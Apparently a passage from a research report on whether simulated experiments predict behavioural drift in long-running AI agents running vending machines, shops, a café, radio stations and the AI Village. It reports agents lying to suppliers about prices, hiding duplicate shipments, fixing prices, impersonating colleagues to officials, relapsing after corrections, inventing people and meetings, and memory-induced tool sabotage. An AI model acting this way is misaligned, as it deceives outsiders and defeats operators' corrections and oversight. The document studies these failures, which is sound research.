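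Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time or the model's reasoning showed that it had invented the number on purpose. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched that price.

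The first of these lies came on day 200 of its run and the second on day 6. Opus evidently didn't need months of trading to invent a quote, so this looks like behavior the model had from the start. To find drift, a laboratory would have to compare the share of dishonest negotiations early and late in the same runs.

Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. This is closer to drift than a single act of concealment because the policy can affect every later shipment.

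### Drift without a calendar

Other experiments count interactions, conversations or stored memories instead of simulated days. Rath modelled 847 office workflows, in which a router agent passes tasks to specialist agents, and scored them from 0 to 1 on an "Agent Stability Index". The index combines 12 measures, such as how consistently agents choose tools and how often they agree, and uses a workflow's first 20 interactions as the baseline for later ones. It fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions. By 600 interactions, nearly half of the agents showed semantic drift, meaning that their output had moved away from the task's original purpose.

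The median of 73 comes from a simulation, not from observing real agents at work. Rath gave the simulated systems the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models, and took the correct answers from the simulation's own parameters. The median therefore depends on the simulation's assumptions about how agents deteriorate.

Some of the reported damage also follows from how the index works. Workflows with a low index needed about three times as many human interventions as those with a high one. But the rate of human intervention is one of the 12 measures in the index, so a workflow that needs more help will score lower by definition.

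It is also unclear how long 73 interactions would take. At the pace of Rath's median workflow, they could take anywhere from about seven weeks to ten months.

In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) found much less drift. They gave 1,238 simulated people the backgrounds and values of real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international poll. These agents then argued in pairs about subjects such as retirement ages and limits on farmers' water use. After each conversation, the agent received a summary of what had happened and any effect on its values, and carried that summary into the next conversation. By the stricter of two standards, values drifted in 1.9 per cent of agents with GPT-4o, 3.9 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.4 per cent with Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model.

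By the same standard, however, between 55 and 68 per cent of agents failed to express their assigned values in the first two conversations. A researcher who compared only the final conversations with the assigned values would have counted most of these failures as drift. The same mistake is easy to make with a deployment record. If an agent's prompt describes it as cautious and it takes risks in its sixth month, a researcher needs the first month's log to find out whether it was ever cautious.

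The drift rates are probably somewhat too low, because the study compared each agent's first two conversations with its complete history of about six, which includes those two. Six conversations of about ten turns each also amount to fewer interactions than Rath's median of 73, so the low rates don't necessarily contradict it. Atif and colleagues say they don't claim to match the pace at which human values change in real life. Their results apply to repeated conversations, with no rule for converting these into weeks or months.

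In both of these experiments, changes build up over a sequence of interactions. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, instead gave agents a finished set of memories. In one of their 105 scenarios, the memories mention that a user likes to skim novels, and the task is to merge a large product catalogue. The agent should choose the "comprehensive" check of the data, but the irrelevant memory can lead it to choose the "quick" one.

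They ran each scenario with no memories, with neutral ones and with biased ones, and calculated

$$r_c = \frac{|D_c|}{|P^*|}, \qquad \Delta = r_b - r_n$$

Here $P^*$ is the set of tool settings that matter for the task, and $D_c$ contains those whose values were worse under condition $c$ than with no memory. The subscripts $b$ and $n$ stand for biased and neutral memories, so $\Delta$ excludes harm from merely having memories in the prompt. Across eight models, biased memories degraded 38% to 83% of the important settings, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories.

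These are worst-case figures, because a language model wrote the scenarios and revised them over four attempts to make GPT-5.2 drift as much as possible. The memories also tended to share words with the tool settings. When the researchers gave each scenario memories from another one, with no shared wording, the effect fell to 85 per cent of its original size for Gemini 3.1 Pro and to 41 per cent for GPT-5.4. So matching words account for much of the effect in some models, but not all of it.

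Dabas and colleagues also ran an automated scanner on the descriptions of 6,062 real tools in a public registry, and it flagged 10 per cent of them as vulnerable. The stress test then caused drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged tools. Weighting these rates by the size of each group implies that about 14 per cent of the tools are vulnerable to memories chosen to cause trouble. Estimating how often real agents go wrong would also require knowing how often they store such memories and use these tools, which only a deployment record can show.

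Even a small share of biased memories caused nearly the full effect. This suggests that, if real agents behave the same way, their settings will change suddenly after a particular note enters memory, rather than gradually over months of use. Common memory software could make such notes more likely, because it often stores a remark about someone's private life as a general preference, without its context.

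### Towns that ran in real time

Akkil and colleagues at the company Emergence AI simulated five towns for 15 days, with clocks in sync with New York's. Each town had ten agents with the same roles, rules and starting resources, and the towns differed only in which models ran the agents. Agents could die if they ran out of energy or if the others voted for it.

| Model | Agents alive after 15 days | Crime | Voting |
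|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | None | 332 votes, 98 per cent in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Rose throughout | Moderate |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | None, all dead within four days | Rose quickly until the agents died | A few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | None | Very little | None |
| All four models mixed | 3 of 10 | Rose, then levelled off | The most votes, with approval near 55 per cent |

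The figures come from one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and report that the numbers varied but the broad outcome stayed the same.

The towns had clearly diverged within the first week, which Akkil and colleagues take as a sign that early data could predict long-term outcomes. Extending a straight line through the first week's crimes would have forecast the second week well in Gemini's town, but would have predicted too many crimes in the mixed town. The same model also behaved differently in the mixed town than among copies of itself, so testing an agent alone may be a poor way to predict what it will do with other agents.

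These towns ran in real time, so they could help measure the error caused by compression itself. A laboratory could rerun them with a faster clock and the same weather and news, then check whether the same outcomes appear. The inhabitants would be simulated in both versions, so their lack of realism could not explain a difference. This would be much cheaper than a comparison with a real deployment, but it wouldn't replace one.

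### Comparisons with real data

None of the results above comes from comparing a simulated agent with a deployed one over time. OpenAI checked its forecasts for GPT-5.4 against real ChatGPT conversations, but the forecasts were about how a new model would reply, not how an agent would change over months.

Andon Labs used experience from its real vending machines to design the second Vending-Bench, including the dishonest suppliers and refund demands. This probably makes the simulation more realistic, but it also makes the machines' earlier records less useful for testing the simulation, because the designers already knew what had happened.

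In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested simulated customers against real ones. Their agent manages 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, and the customers come from a statistical model of six months of sales at 99 real machines. To test this model, they fitted it to records from before an eight-week period, gave it the products actually stocked in 67 machines during those weeks, and compared its simulated sales with the actual sales.

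The simulation's total sales were within 0.7 per cent of the real figure. It was much less accurate for individual machines in individual weeks, where its errors added up to 47 per cent of the units sold. A no-change baseline, which carried forward each machine's average from the previous four weeks, had an error of 56 per cent. The simulation beat this baseline, but its total was accurate mostly because the individual errors cancelled out.

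Shi and colleagues checked the customers only at ordinary prices, so they did not test how customers respond to price changes. An agent that experiments with prices will soon set prices that the check did not cover. Four of the five agents made less money than a simple stock-control rule. The sales records can't show whether those agents would do equally badly with real machines, because the check covered only the customers.

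Andon Labs has begun to test agents with real money as well. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon ran five businesses each and that all 15 lost money. Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, but made no sales. The agents had to launch new businesses in less than 1 per cent of a year, so these losses don't contradict the profits in Vending-Bench 2.

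### Predictions that a record could refute

The experiments do make predictions that someone could check against the logs of real agents:

- The best 2026 models should keep working at a steady rate for a year. A lasting fall in a shop agent's daily activity, while customers and deliveries stayed the same, would count against this. The 2025 breakdowns are harder to check, because the real shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) ran for only about a month with Claude Sonnet 3.7.
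- Opus 5.5 should invent competing quotes in real negotiations, and should start within weeks. A few hundred negotiations without an invented quote would count against this.
- Half of real workflows like Rath's should fall below 0.85 on the stability index within about 73 interactions. The decline should then speed up, from 0.08 points per 50 interactions in the first 100 to 0.19 between interactions 300 and 400.
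- An assistant's tool settings should change soon after it stores an irrelevant preference, and should change back if someone deletes the note. A slow change that began before the note arrived would point to another cause.
- Agents that depart from their assigned values should mostly do so in their first few conversations. A record in which they began faithfully and changed months later would contradict this.
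- Adding a different model to a group of agents should change how the existing ones behave. This needs a record that covers several such additions, because a single one could coincide with some other change.

Rath's prediction is probably the easiest to test, since a busy agent can produce several hundred interactions in a few weeks. It is also one of the more informative, because the no-change baseline predicts steady work and stable values but not an accelerating decline.

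A single real agent that disagrees with Vending-Bench would not settle much, because five runs per model are too few for the ranking test.

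## Observation: shops, a café and radio stations run by agents

Since 2025, Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, has had AI agents run real businesses, including office vending machines, a shop in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and four radio stations. The records from the shops and the café consist of cash balances and many anecdotes. For one of the radio stations, Andon Labs has also published dated counts of a phrase the agent kept repeating, which makes that station's record the best of these for checking a drift experiment.

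### Project Vend's first month

The first shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran it for about a month in spring 2025. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat service. As in Vending-Bench, it could keep notes.

Even this real shop was partly simulated. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and Anthropic says the agent's email tool couldn't send real emails. The customers were real, but they worked at Anthropic and tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it.

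Claudius lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells for $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, gave one away, and for a time asked customers to pay into an account it had invented. Anthropic doesn't report whether such mistakes became more common over the month. They may only reflect Sonnet 3.7's limited skill at running a shop, in which case a short test would have revealed them too.

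The discounts are more relevant to drift, because the change Claudius intended didn't last. It gave Anthropic employees 25 per cent off. When one of them pointed out that employees made up 99 per cent of its customers, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. A laboratory could correct an agent and count the days, or the customer messages, until the old behaviour returns. Vending-Bench can't measure this, because its simulation has no employer to correct the agent.

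On 31 March, Claudius described discussing restocking with Sarah, an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it sent many emails to Anthropic's security team. Claudius then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes describe a meeting, which never took place, where security staff explained that someone had modified it to believe it was human, as a joke. Claudius repeated this explanation to its customers and went back to work.

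The episode ended within two days, so it doesn't count as drift, and Anthropic never established what triggered it. One episode in a month is also too little data to estimate precisely how often such episodes occur. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one every three years to between five and six a month, and almost any simulation would predict a rate inside that range.

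Andon Labs had published Vending-Bench before the shop opened, and its simulated agents had already behaved in similar ways, including sending alarmed messages to the authorities and, in one run, recovering after noticing a date. The simulation gave warning that this could happen, but nobody used it to predict when or how often.

### Project Vend's second phase

Anthropic and Andon Labs changed many things at once for the second phase, which ran through the later part of 2025. Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. It got customer-tracking software, a web browser, reminders and an inventory system that always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. A second agent, Seymour Cash, became chief executive, and a third, Clothius, designed merchandise. The business also expanded to New York and London. Anthropic writes that the two phases are not cleanly separated because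 it kept revising the setup.

Loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by the end. The operators wanted this improvement and worked for it, so it isn't drift. So many things changed at once that nobody can say how much the new models contributed. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was a prompt that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a customer.

After Seymour Cash became chief executive, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But Cash also tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. The total amount of money the agents let customers keep would have been a better measure of strictness than discounts alone, which would have suggested that the business had become much stricter.

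The customers also changed. Anthropic's employees gradually tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which improved its margins without any change in the agent. The company then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the setups from both phases, and they soon found ways to get things for free. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the newsroom's machine went bankrupt after the reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, so the agent could still be exploited. A compressed experiment would have predicted too many discounts at Anthropic if its simulated customers never got bored, and would have missed the newsroom giveaways if they were polite.

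Some mornings, staff found that Claudius and Seymour Cash had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". By the agents' own account, one chat lasted 12 hours and 47 minutes. In a footnote, Anthropic links these chats to the "spiritual bliss attractor state", a tendency it had already described in the Claude 4 models, in which two copies left to talk to each other in the laboratory often turned to spiritual themes. This is probably the best case in these records of behaviour from a short test later appearing in agents at work. However, it shows only that the tendency occurred in both settings. Firmer prompts eventually stopped the chats, and Anthropic gives no nightly count that would show whether they had been getting longer.

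Accounts of the vending business's success vary by source and date. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. By June 2026, Lukas Petersson, one of the company's founders, had told Fortune (2026) that the business at Anthropic did so well after six months that it became "a bit boring", and that humans probably couldn't do much better. Both accounts may be accurate, given the new models and tools. But Fortune also describes the agent as working without human input, while Anthropic's December 2025 account describes people rescuing it from difficult customers.

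### Andon Market

Andon Labs opened a physical shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco in April 2026 and put an agent called Luna in charge. It gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). It chose the stock, set the opening hours and hired the staff, and it monitors the shop through security cameras.

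The shop's most likely example of drift involves an attendance policy that Luna wrote, then lost track of while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Over several months, Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training but took no action under the employee's contract. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules and to consider whether the employee was still a good fit. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee in August.

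Luna's memory presumably still held the policy in its original wording, since Luna could find it when asked. If so, the measure that Lam and colleagues propose, which compares an agent's notes with the true account, would have shown no drift, even though Luna wasn't consulting the policy. A test for this kind of drift has to check whether the agent applies a rule when it is relevant.

Another possibility is that Luna never enforced its written policy, even in the first weeks, in which case its behavior didn't drift. Atif and colleagues found the same ambiguity in their simulated people, most of whom departed from their assigned values from the start. Settling the question would require a log of the first few late arrivals and what Luna did about each.

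By September the shop's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, according to an SFGate report that Slashdot quotes, and sales were bringing in far less than the cost of running the model. The balance fell by about $8,000 a month on average, but some of that money must have gone toward fitting out the shop, so the average is a poor forecast of the next month's drop. The balance is no better a measure of drift here than in Vending-Bench, since an agent that never changed would still lose money every month if nobody wanted its candles and board games.

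The shop's human staff also make it harder to see what the agent does. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because that would leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also keeps mistaking an electrical cover for a stray coaster and sending him requests to remove it. In Vending-Bench, a second agent carries out the physical work, so instructions that a sensible clerk would ignore may take full effect in the simulated shop.

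### The Stockholm café

Another agent, Mona, has managed a café in Stockholm since mid-April 2026. Mona hires staff, orders supplies and deals with the authorities, while human baristas make the coffee. The café started with a budget of just over $21,000. Within about a month it had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink and had less than $5,000 left, although much of the money went on one-time setup costs, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026).

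Some of Mona's odd purchases came too early to count as drift. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café that has no stove. When the staff explained that they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

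Other purchases may reflect a process that builds up over time. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits, and it bought too much bread on some days and none on others. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports the explanation Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs gave the Associated Press, which is that the model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and Mona completely forgets old orders once they drop out of this context. If she is right, duplicate orders should be rare until the context first fills up, then recur after roughly constant amounts of text, so a busy week would produce more of them than a quiet one. A simulation could reproduce this pattern by matching the amount of text, without matching the elapsed time. The order history would be enough to test the explanation.

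Mona also sent emails to Stockholm's alcohol licensing department in the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. Someone told it to stop. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona then did it again under a different colleague's name. Claudius similarly accepted a correction about its discounts and later went back to offering them. Mona may have forgotten the instruction or taken it to apply only to the first colleague. A laboratory could distinguish the two by repeating the test with the instruction still in the prompt.

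The café also helps map simulated time to real time. Business Today (2026) reports that Mona wakes about every half hour to answer emails and make decisions. If it does this around the clock, it wakes about 48 times a day. An agent in the second Vending-Bench sends 3,000 to 6,000 messages per simulated year, or about 8 to 16 a day. If Mona sent only one message each time it woke, it would send as many in two to four months, and it would take less time if it sent more.

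Tuutti (2026) found in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that, seven months after opening, the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that running the model often cost as much as the day's revenue or more. With so few sales, a change is hard to detect. If sales fell from eight a day to six because Mona had become a worse manager, researchers would need about four weeks of records from before the change and four weeks from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop. The weather would also change over that time, which could affect sales.

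### Andon FM

The four radio stations, together called Andon FM, produce plenty of data because they broadcast day and night. The agents fill some of the time between songs with topics they find on the web. In the starting prompt, Andon Labs told them to develop a radio personality and turn a profit, and added, "As far as you know, you will broadcast forever." Andon Labs' *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the station run by DJ Gemini, an agent that uses Google's Gemini models.

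| Date | What happened at DJ Gemini's station |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro starts broadcasting |
| About 14 December | It begins pairing historical disasters with ironic songs |
| 17 December | Gemini 3 Flash replaces it, and corporate jargon creeps in |
| 6 January 2026 | First use of "Stay in the manifest" |
| 10 January | 80 uses a day |
| 14 January | 229 uses a day |
| From February | A fixed template in about 99 per cent of sessions, for 84 days |
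| 28 April | Gemini 3 Flash stops |
| 30 April | Gemini 3.1 Pro takes over |

Andon Labs describes the experiment as half a year long, but this table covers only the 154 days (about five months) up to the company's post of 13 May.

In its first few days, DJ Gemini sounded like a good human presenter. It introduced "Here Comes the Sun" with the story of George Harrison writing it in Eric Clapton's garden. Four days in, it was running out of material and started talking about mass deaths. It described a cyclone that killed an estimated 500,000 people in East Pakistan, then played "Timber", whose chorus includes the words "it's going down". The model's reasoning shows that it chose the song for that line. No one had changed the model by then, so a model change can't explain the new behaviour. Andon Labs replaced the model three days later, so we can't know whether the behaviour would have lasted.

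The jargon is harder to interpret. Phrases such as "structural recalibration" and "visceral anchors" appeared after Gemini 3 Flash took over, so they may just be how that model talks when it has to fill airtime. A laboratory could check by giving a fresh copy of Gemini 3 Flash the same prompt with no broadcasting history. If the jargon appeared on the first day, it came with the change of model, whereas a delay of weeks would mean the jargon developed gradually.

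The catchphrase is much better evidence of drift. It first appeared 20 days into Gemini 3 Flash's time at the station, became common within a week and stayed. The most obvious explanation is feedback: an agent that sees its own recent broadcasts copies their style, which puts more of the same into its next prompt. An unrecorded change to the prompt or the tools in early January could also have started it. Running several fresh copies for a month would help distinguish these explanations too. If each copy settled on a different catchphrase, the cause would be feedback amplifying random differences. If they all settled on "Stay in the manifest", the phrase would have to come from the model or the setup.

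By 14 January the phrase went out 229 times a day, or about once every six minutes. Suppose a researcher had tried to predict this on 10 January, counting the first day as a single use. A straight line through the first and fifth days gives about 160 uses for the 14th, while exponential growth gives 6,400, or one every 13 or 14 seconds. The real figure was much closer to the straight line, probably because a presenter can sign off only so many times an hour. A compressed run would have added something useful if it had predicted how fast the phrase would spread and where it would level off.

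The value of any forecast would also have depended heavily on its date. The no-change baseline would have missed the catchphrase entirely if applied on 5 January, but would have been almost perfect for the next twelve weeks if applied on 1 February. The 84 days of the template, counted from 1 February, end on 25 April, just before Andon Labs took Gemini 3 Flash off the air. Because the change took only a few weeks, a study that scored every day from December to April equally would reward a forecaster for always predicting no change.

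These counts also suggest how long a compressed run would need to be. If DJ Gemini spoke about as often in December as it used the phrase in mid-January, it made roughly 4,600 announcements under Gemini 3 Flash before the phrase first appeared. The original Vending-Bench stops an agent after 2,000 messages. Even if each announcement took only one message, a radio experiment with that limit would have ended after nine days, eleven days before the phrase appeared.

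Andon Labs chose to count the phrase "Stay in the manifest" because it had become so frequent. No laboratory would have predicted that phrase, and it wouldn't need to. A fair forecast needs a measure that doesn't depend on knowing the phrase in advance, such as the share of four-word sequences in a day's broadcasts that also appeared in the previous week. Researchers could calculate this for every station and for Claudius's overnight chats.

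On another station, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its subject matter, and its vocabulary shifted from devotional to activist. The devotional phase resembles the overnight chats at Project Vend, where Claude models also had hours to fill and little to respond to. Something other than drift could also explain the activist phase, because an agent that looks up the news will use the language of protest when protests are in the news. Comparing announcements about news and music would help distinguish these explanations, since the news alone would be an unlikely cause if the activist vocabulary spread to introductions for love songs.

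The station run by Grok, xAI's model, became repetitive and remained so after Andon Labs replaced the model, so the original model's weights are probably not the only cause. The new model could have read repetitive material in the agent's notes, schedule or recent broadcasts and continued it. Successive versions of Grok might also share the same weakness. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to run both models on air with empty histories, and separately analyse any repetition that started or stopped when the stations moved to different agent software.

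### Simulated and real businesses compared

Anthropic set up Project Vend partly because it thought simulations such as Vending-Bench were limited predictors of how agents would behave in the real world. The table compares the simulated vending business with the real businesses, and includes the radio stations where they are comparable.

| Seen in | Behaviour | Simulated business | Real businesses |
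|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Breakdown during a dispute over deliveries or restocking | Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported its daily fee to the FBI | Claudius claimed to be human and emailed security |
| Both | Getting stuck in repetition | o3-mini typed the names of tools for about 1,300 messages | DJ Gemini's catchphrase; Claudius's overnight chats |
| Both | Deceiving outsiders to get a better result | Opus 5.5 invented price quotes | Mona signed emails with colleagues' names |
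| Simulation only | Sales stopping for good | Common among the agents of early 2025 | Not reported |
| Simulation only | Fixing prices with rivals | Opus 5 in all six of its games | No rival agents to collude with |
| Reality only | Giving in to customers who haggle | Customers in the first version could only buy or not buy | Frequent, especially with hostile customers |
| Reality only | Going back to a behaviour after a correction | Nobody corrects the agent | Claudius's discounts; Mona's emails |
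| Reality only | Losing track of its own staff rules | No staff to manage | Luna's attendance policy |
| Not measured in both | Ordering again after forgetting an earlier order | No published count | Mona's gloves and napkins, without a rate |
| Not measured in both | Daily activity over many months | Steady in the best models | No published count |

The three behaviours seen in both settings match only in that they occurred in both. The match is loosest for repetition, because typing the names of tools is a malfunction that stops the business, while a radio station can broadcast a catchphrase 229 times a day and keep running. Both kinds of repetition might come from the agent imitating its own recent output, but neither record includes a test of this.

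The deceptions differ in a similar way. Both agents lied to outsiders to do their jobs better, Opus 5.5 to get lower prices and Mona to get faster replies. Vending-Bench would have justified a general warning to watch what an agent tells outsiders, but the simulation has no licensing office, so it would not have led anyone to check the signatures on emails to one.

Most of the behaviours seen only in reality involve people who can haggle, correct the agent or come to work late, which the simulated people couldn't do. Vending-Bench could include an owner who corrects the agent and a worker with a poor attendance record. The simulation could then help predict how often the next shop's agent relapses.

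The rows that apply only to the simulation are weak evidence against the simulation. Claudius's first phase was too short to test for the early breakdowns. The newer agents at Andon Market and the café have been in charge for longer, with no reports that they have stopped working. This fits the second Vending-Bench and the no-change baseline equally well.

The simulated and real businesses differ most in money. GPT-6 Astra finished its simulated year with about 19 times what the year had cost to run. At the café, running the model often costs as much as the day's takings. This is partly because a formula sends customers to the simulated machine, while a real café has to attract them. But different models ran the two businesses, and a café is harder to manage than a vending machine. To separate these causes, Andon Labs could put the café's real customer numbers into a simulation and see whether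 the simulated agent still makes a profit.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

No row of the table compares the same model doing the same job. The simulated breakdowns involved Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, and the simulated lies came from Opus 5.5. The real shops used Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and the café uses a Gemini model. Outsiders can't always tell which model an agent uses. Business Today found that some reports attributed Mona to Claude and others to Gemini. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 differed sharply over price-fixing, so a mismatch between a simulated agent and a real one could easily come from the model alone. Forks of the radio and store agents, which continue from the agents' own histories, allow a closer comparison.

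Each business has also run only once. A second Luna might have enforced its attendance policy from the first day, and a second DJ Gemini might never have developed a catchphrase. Andon Labs can't recreate the conditions of spring 2026 in Cow Hollow, but it could start several radio stations with the same model on the same day. This would cost far less than opening more shops and would show how much real agents running the same model differ by chance.

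People at Andon Labs and Anthropic intervened throughout. They reminded Luna of its policy, told the agents at Project Vend what the law allowed and rewrote prompts to end the overnight chats. The records therefore show how agents behave when somebody stops them after a while. A simulation without an operator might predict that an employee would keep arriving late indefinitely. Even if that is what would have happened without intervention, the prediction would not match the record, because Andon Labs stepped in. A study should either simulate these interventions or end each forecast at the first one.

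Almost all public information about these businesses comes from Andon Labs, its partner Anthropic or reporters who talked to them. Andon Labs told PYMNTS that it runs the café to expose the ways agents fail, so its posts probably contain more failures than an ordinary week would. In its safety report, the company says it anonymised the examples and cut messages it considered irrelevant. Andon Labs also benefits from publicity. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no purpose in Andon Market beyond marketing for the company, and admits that covering the dismissal serves the company's interests. In September, Andon Labs began offering Pion, the software that runs its businesses, to other companies through a waiting list, which gives it a reason to publicise successes too.

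This kind of selection most distorts estimates of how often something happens. We know about the 3,000 gloves but not about the hundreds of orders that were presumably sensible. The count of DJ Gemini's catchphrase is more reliable because it covers whole days of broadcasting, although Andon Labs still chose which phrase and which days to publish. Andon Labs could remove most of the doubt by releasing complete transcripts from all four stations and the date of every change to their models, prompts and tools.

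More records are on the way. Andon Labs says it built Pion to enable many more real-world experiments than it could run itself. It is also collecting results from businesses that agents invent and launch on their own, and it lists their sales and losses in *Make Me a Million-Bench*. One, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two sales and lost $503. Eight of the businesses had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142, so they will need to stay open much longer before anyone can look for drift in them.

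## Observation: the AI Village, a multi-agent record of more than a year

The AI Village has run since 2 April 2025, so it has the long history that Andon Labs' newest businesses lack. AI Digest, the research initiative behind it, has opened almost all of its data to researchers. One agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, has been there for 19 months and has repeatedly concluded that its computer was broken or under attack, when the problem was mostly that it was clicking in the wrong place. People and other agents have talked it out of this belief more than once, so researchers can use its record to measure how long a correction lasts.

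### How the Village works

Each agent has its own Linux computer, internet access and an email account, and the agents share a group chat. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky counts 16 shared goals between April and December 2025, each lasting 20 to 80 hours. The agents raised about $2,000 for charity, brought 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park and recruited 39 people for an experiment. They depend on real people to donate, turn up or reply, unlike the agents in the simulated towns that Akkil and colleagues built.

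The agents write their own memories and repeatedly condense them. Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, describes in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* how this loses information. An agent may keep the conclusion that it checked a document thoroughly but drop its doubts about the check, and then treat the matter as settled. Agents can ask another model to search the chat history, but Kozobarich found that they rarely go back to the records they make.

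A single note can change an agent's habits at once. In a memory entry on AI Digest's site, an agent describes getting stuck in a loop after it opened the Village's website and saw its own live feed. It wrote itself a rule never to visit the site again. Dabas and colleagues' experiments also suggested that one note can cause a sudden change.

AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a page of statistics about that agent, lists 358,414 computer actions and 43,181 messages in 2,038 hours. At one note per 40 actions, this comes to about five notes an hour, or 10,000 in all. The agent must have rewritten its notes far fewer times than that, because it adds most notes to the end and changes older text only when it condenses. A compressed village would have to match the number of rewrites if errors build up with each one.

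### The dataset and its change log

AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* is a nearly complete export of the project's database, which the team refreshes about once a week.

| Contents | Approximate rows |
|---|---|
| Computer-use turns, each with the action, the model's messages, the tool's output and a link to any screenshot | 1.14 million |
| Messages from the few agents that ran on Claude Code, a different scaffold | 245,000 |
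| Timeline events, such as talking, waiting or starting a computer session | 233,000 |
| Memory entries | 165,000 |
| Chat messages from agents and people | 123,000 |
| Shared goals, with start and end times | 45 |

At 40 actions per note, 1.14 million turns would produce only about 30,000 notes, far fewer than the 165,000 memory entries. Researchers should therefore find out what one row stands for before using this table to count rewrites.

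AI Digest leaves out the raw model-call logs, which contain the exact prompts, but may share them with vetted researchers. Without these logs, a laboratory has to use an agent's memory, its recent actions and the chat to reconstruct what the agent saw.

Researchers must apply for access to the data and say what they plan to do with it. They may analyse it, but the terms forbid them to try to identify people in it, or to train or fine-tune AI systems on it without written permission. A laboratory would therefore need permission to train a model to simulate strangers using the emails that real strangers sent to the agents. Researchers must also cite AI Digest and tell it about anything they publish.

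The Village's software isn't open source, so AI Digest publishes a dated log of changes to the prompts, tools, models, memory system and roster, and asks researchers to read it before drawing conclusions about behaviour over time. Kozobarich gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept promising progress and then quit 80 minutes early, and the Village eventually needed an automatic nudge for idle agents. A researcher who didn't know about the nudge might think the agent had recovered by itself.

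Because changes to the scaffolding are dated, researchers can compare an agent's behaviour just before and just after each one. They can also look for drift in the periods between changes. In a laboratory, they could make the same changes at the corresponding points in a compressed version of the village.

### What else changed

The agents' working hours changed even when the scaffolding stayed the same. Agents ran for two hours a day in spring 2025, three in the summer and four or five by the end of the year. By July 2026 they ran for eight, according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*. A working month now contains four times as much activity as it did at the start, so a behaviour that builds up with each action would appear to develop four times as fast when plotted by date. The Village's day numbers don't correct for this because they count every calendar day, even though the agents had most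 weekends off. For example, day 274 was 31 December 2025 and day 419 was 25 May 2026.

The roster grew from four agents to 27, which can hide drift in any average taken over the whole Village. Suppose four agents each misreport 10 per cent of their work, and over a year this rises to 12 per cent. If seven newer agents that misreport only 2 per cent join them, the average falls to 5.6 per cent, even though every original agent got worse. Researchers can avoid this by following each agent separately, but they still have to consider that the agent's companions changed, which may affect how it behaves, as happened in the mixed simulated town.

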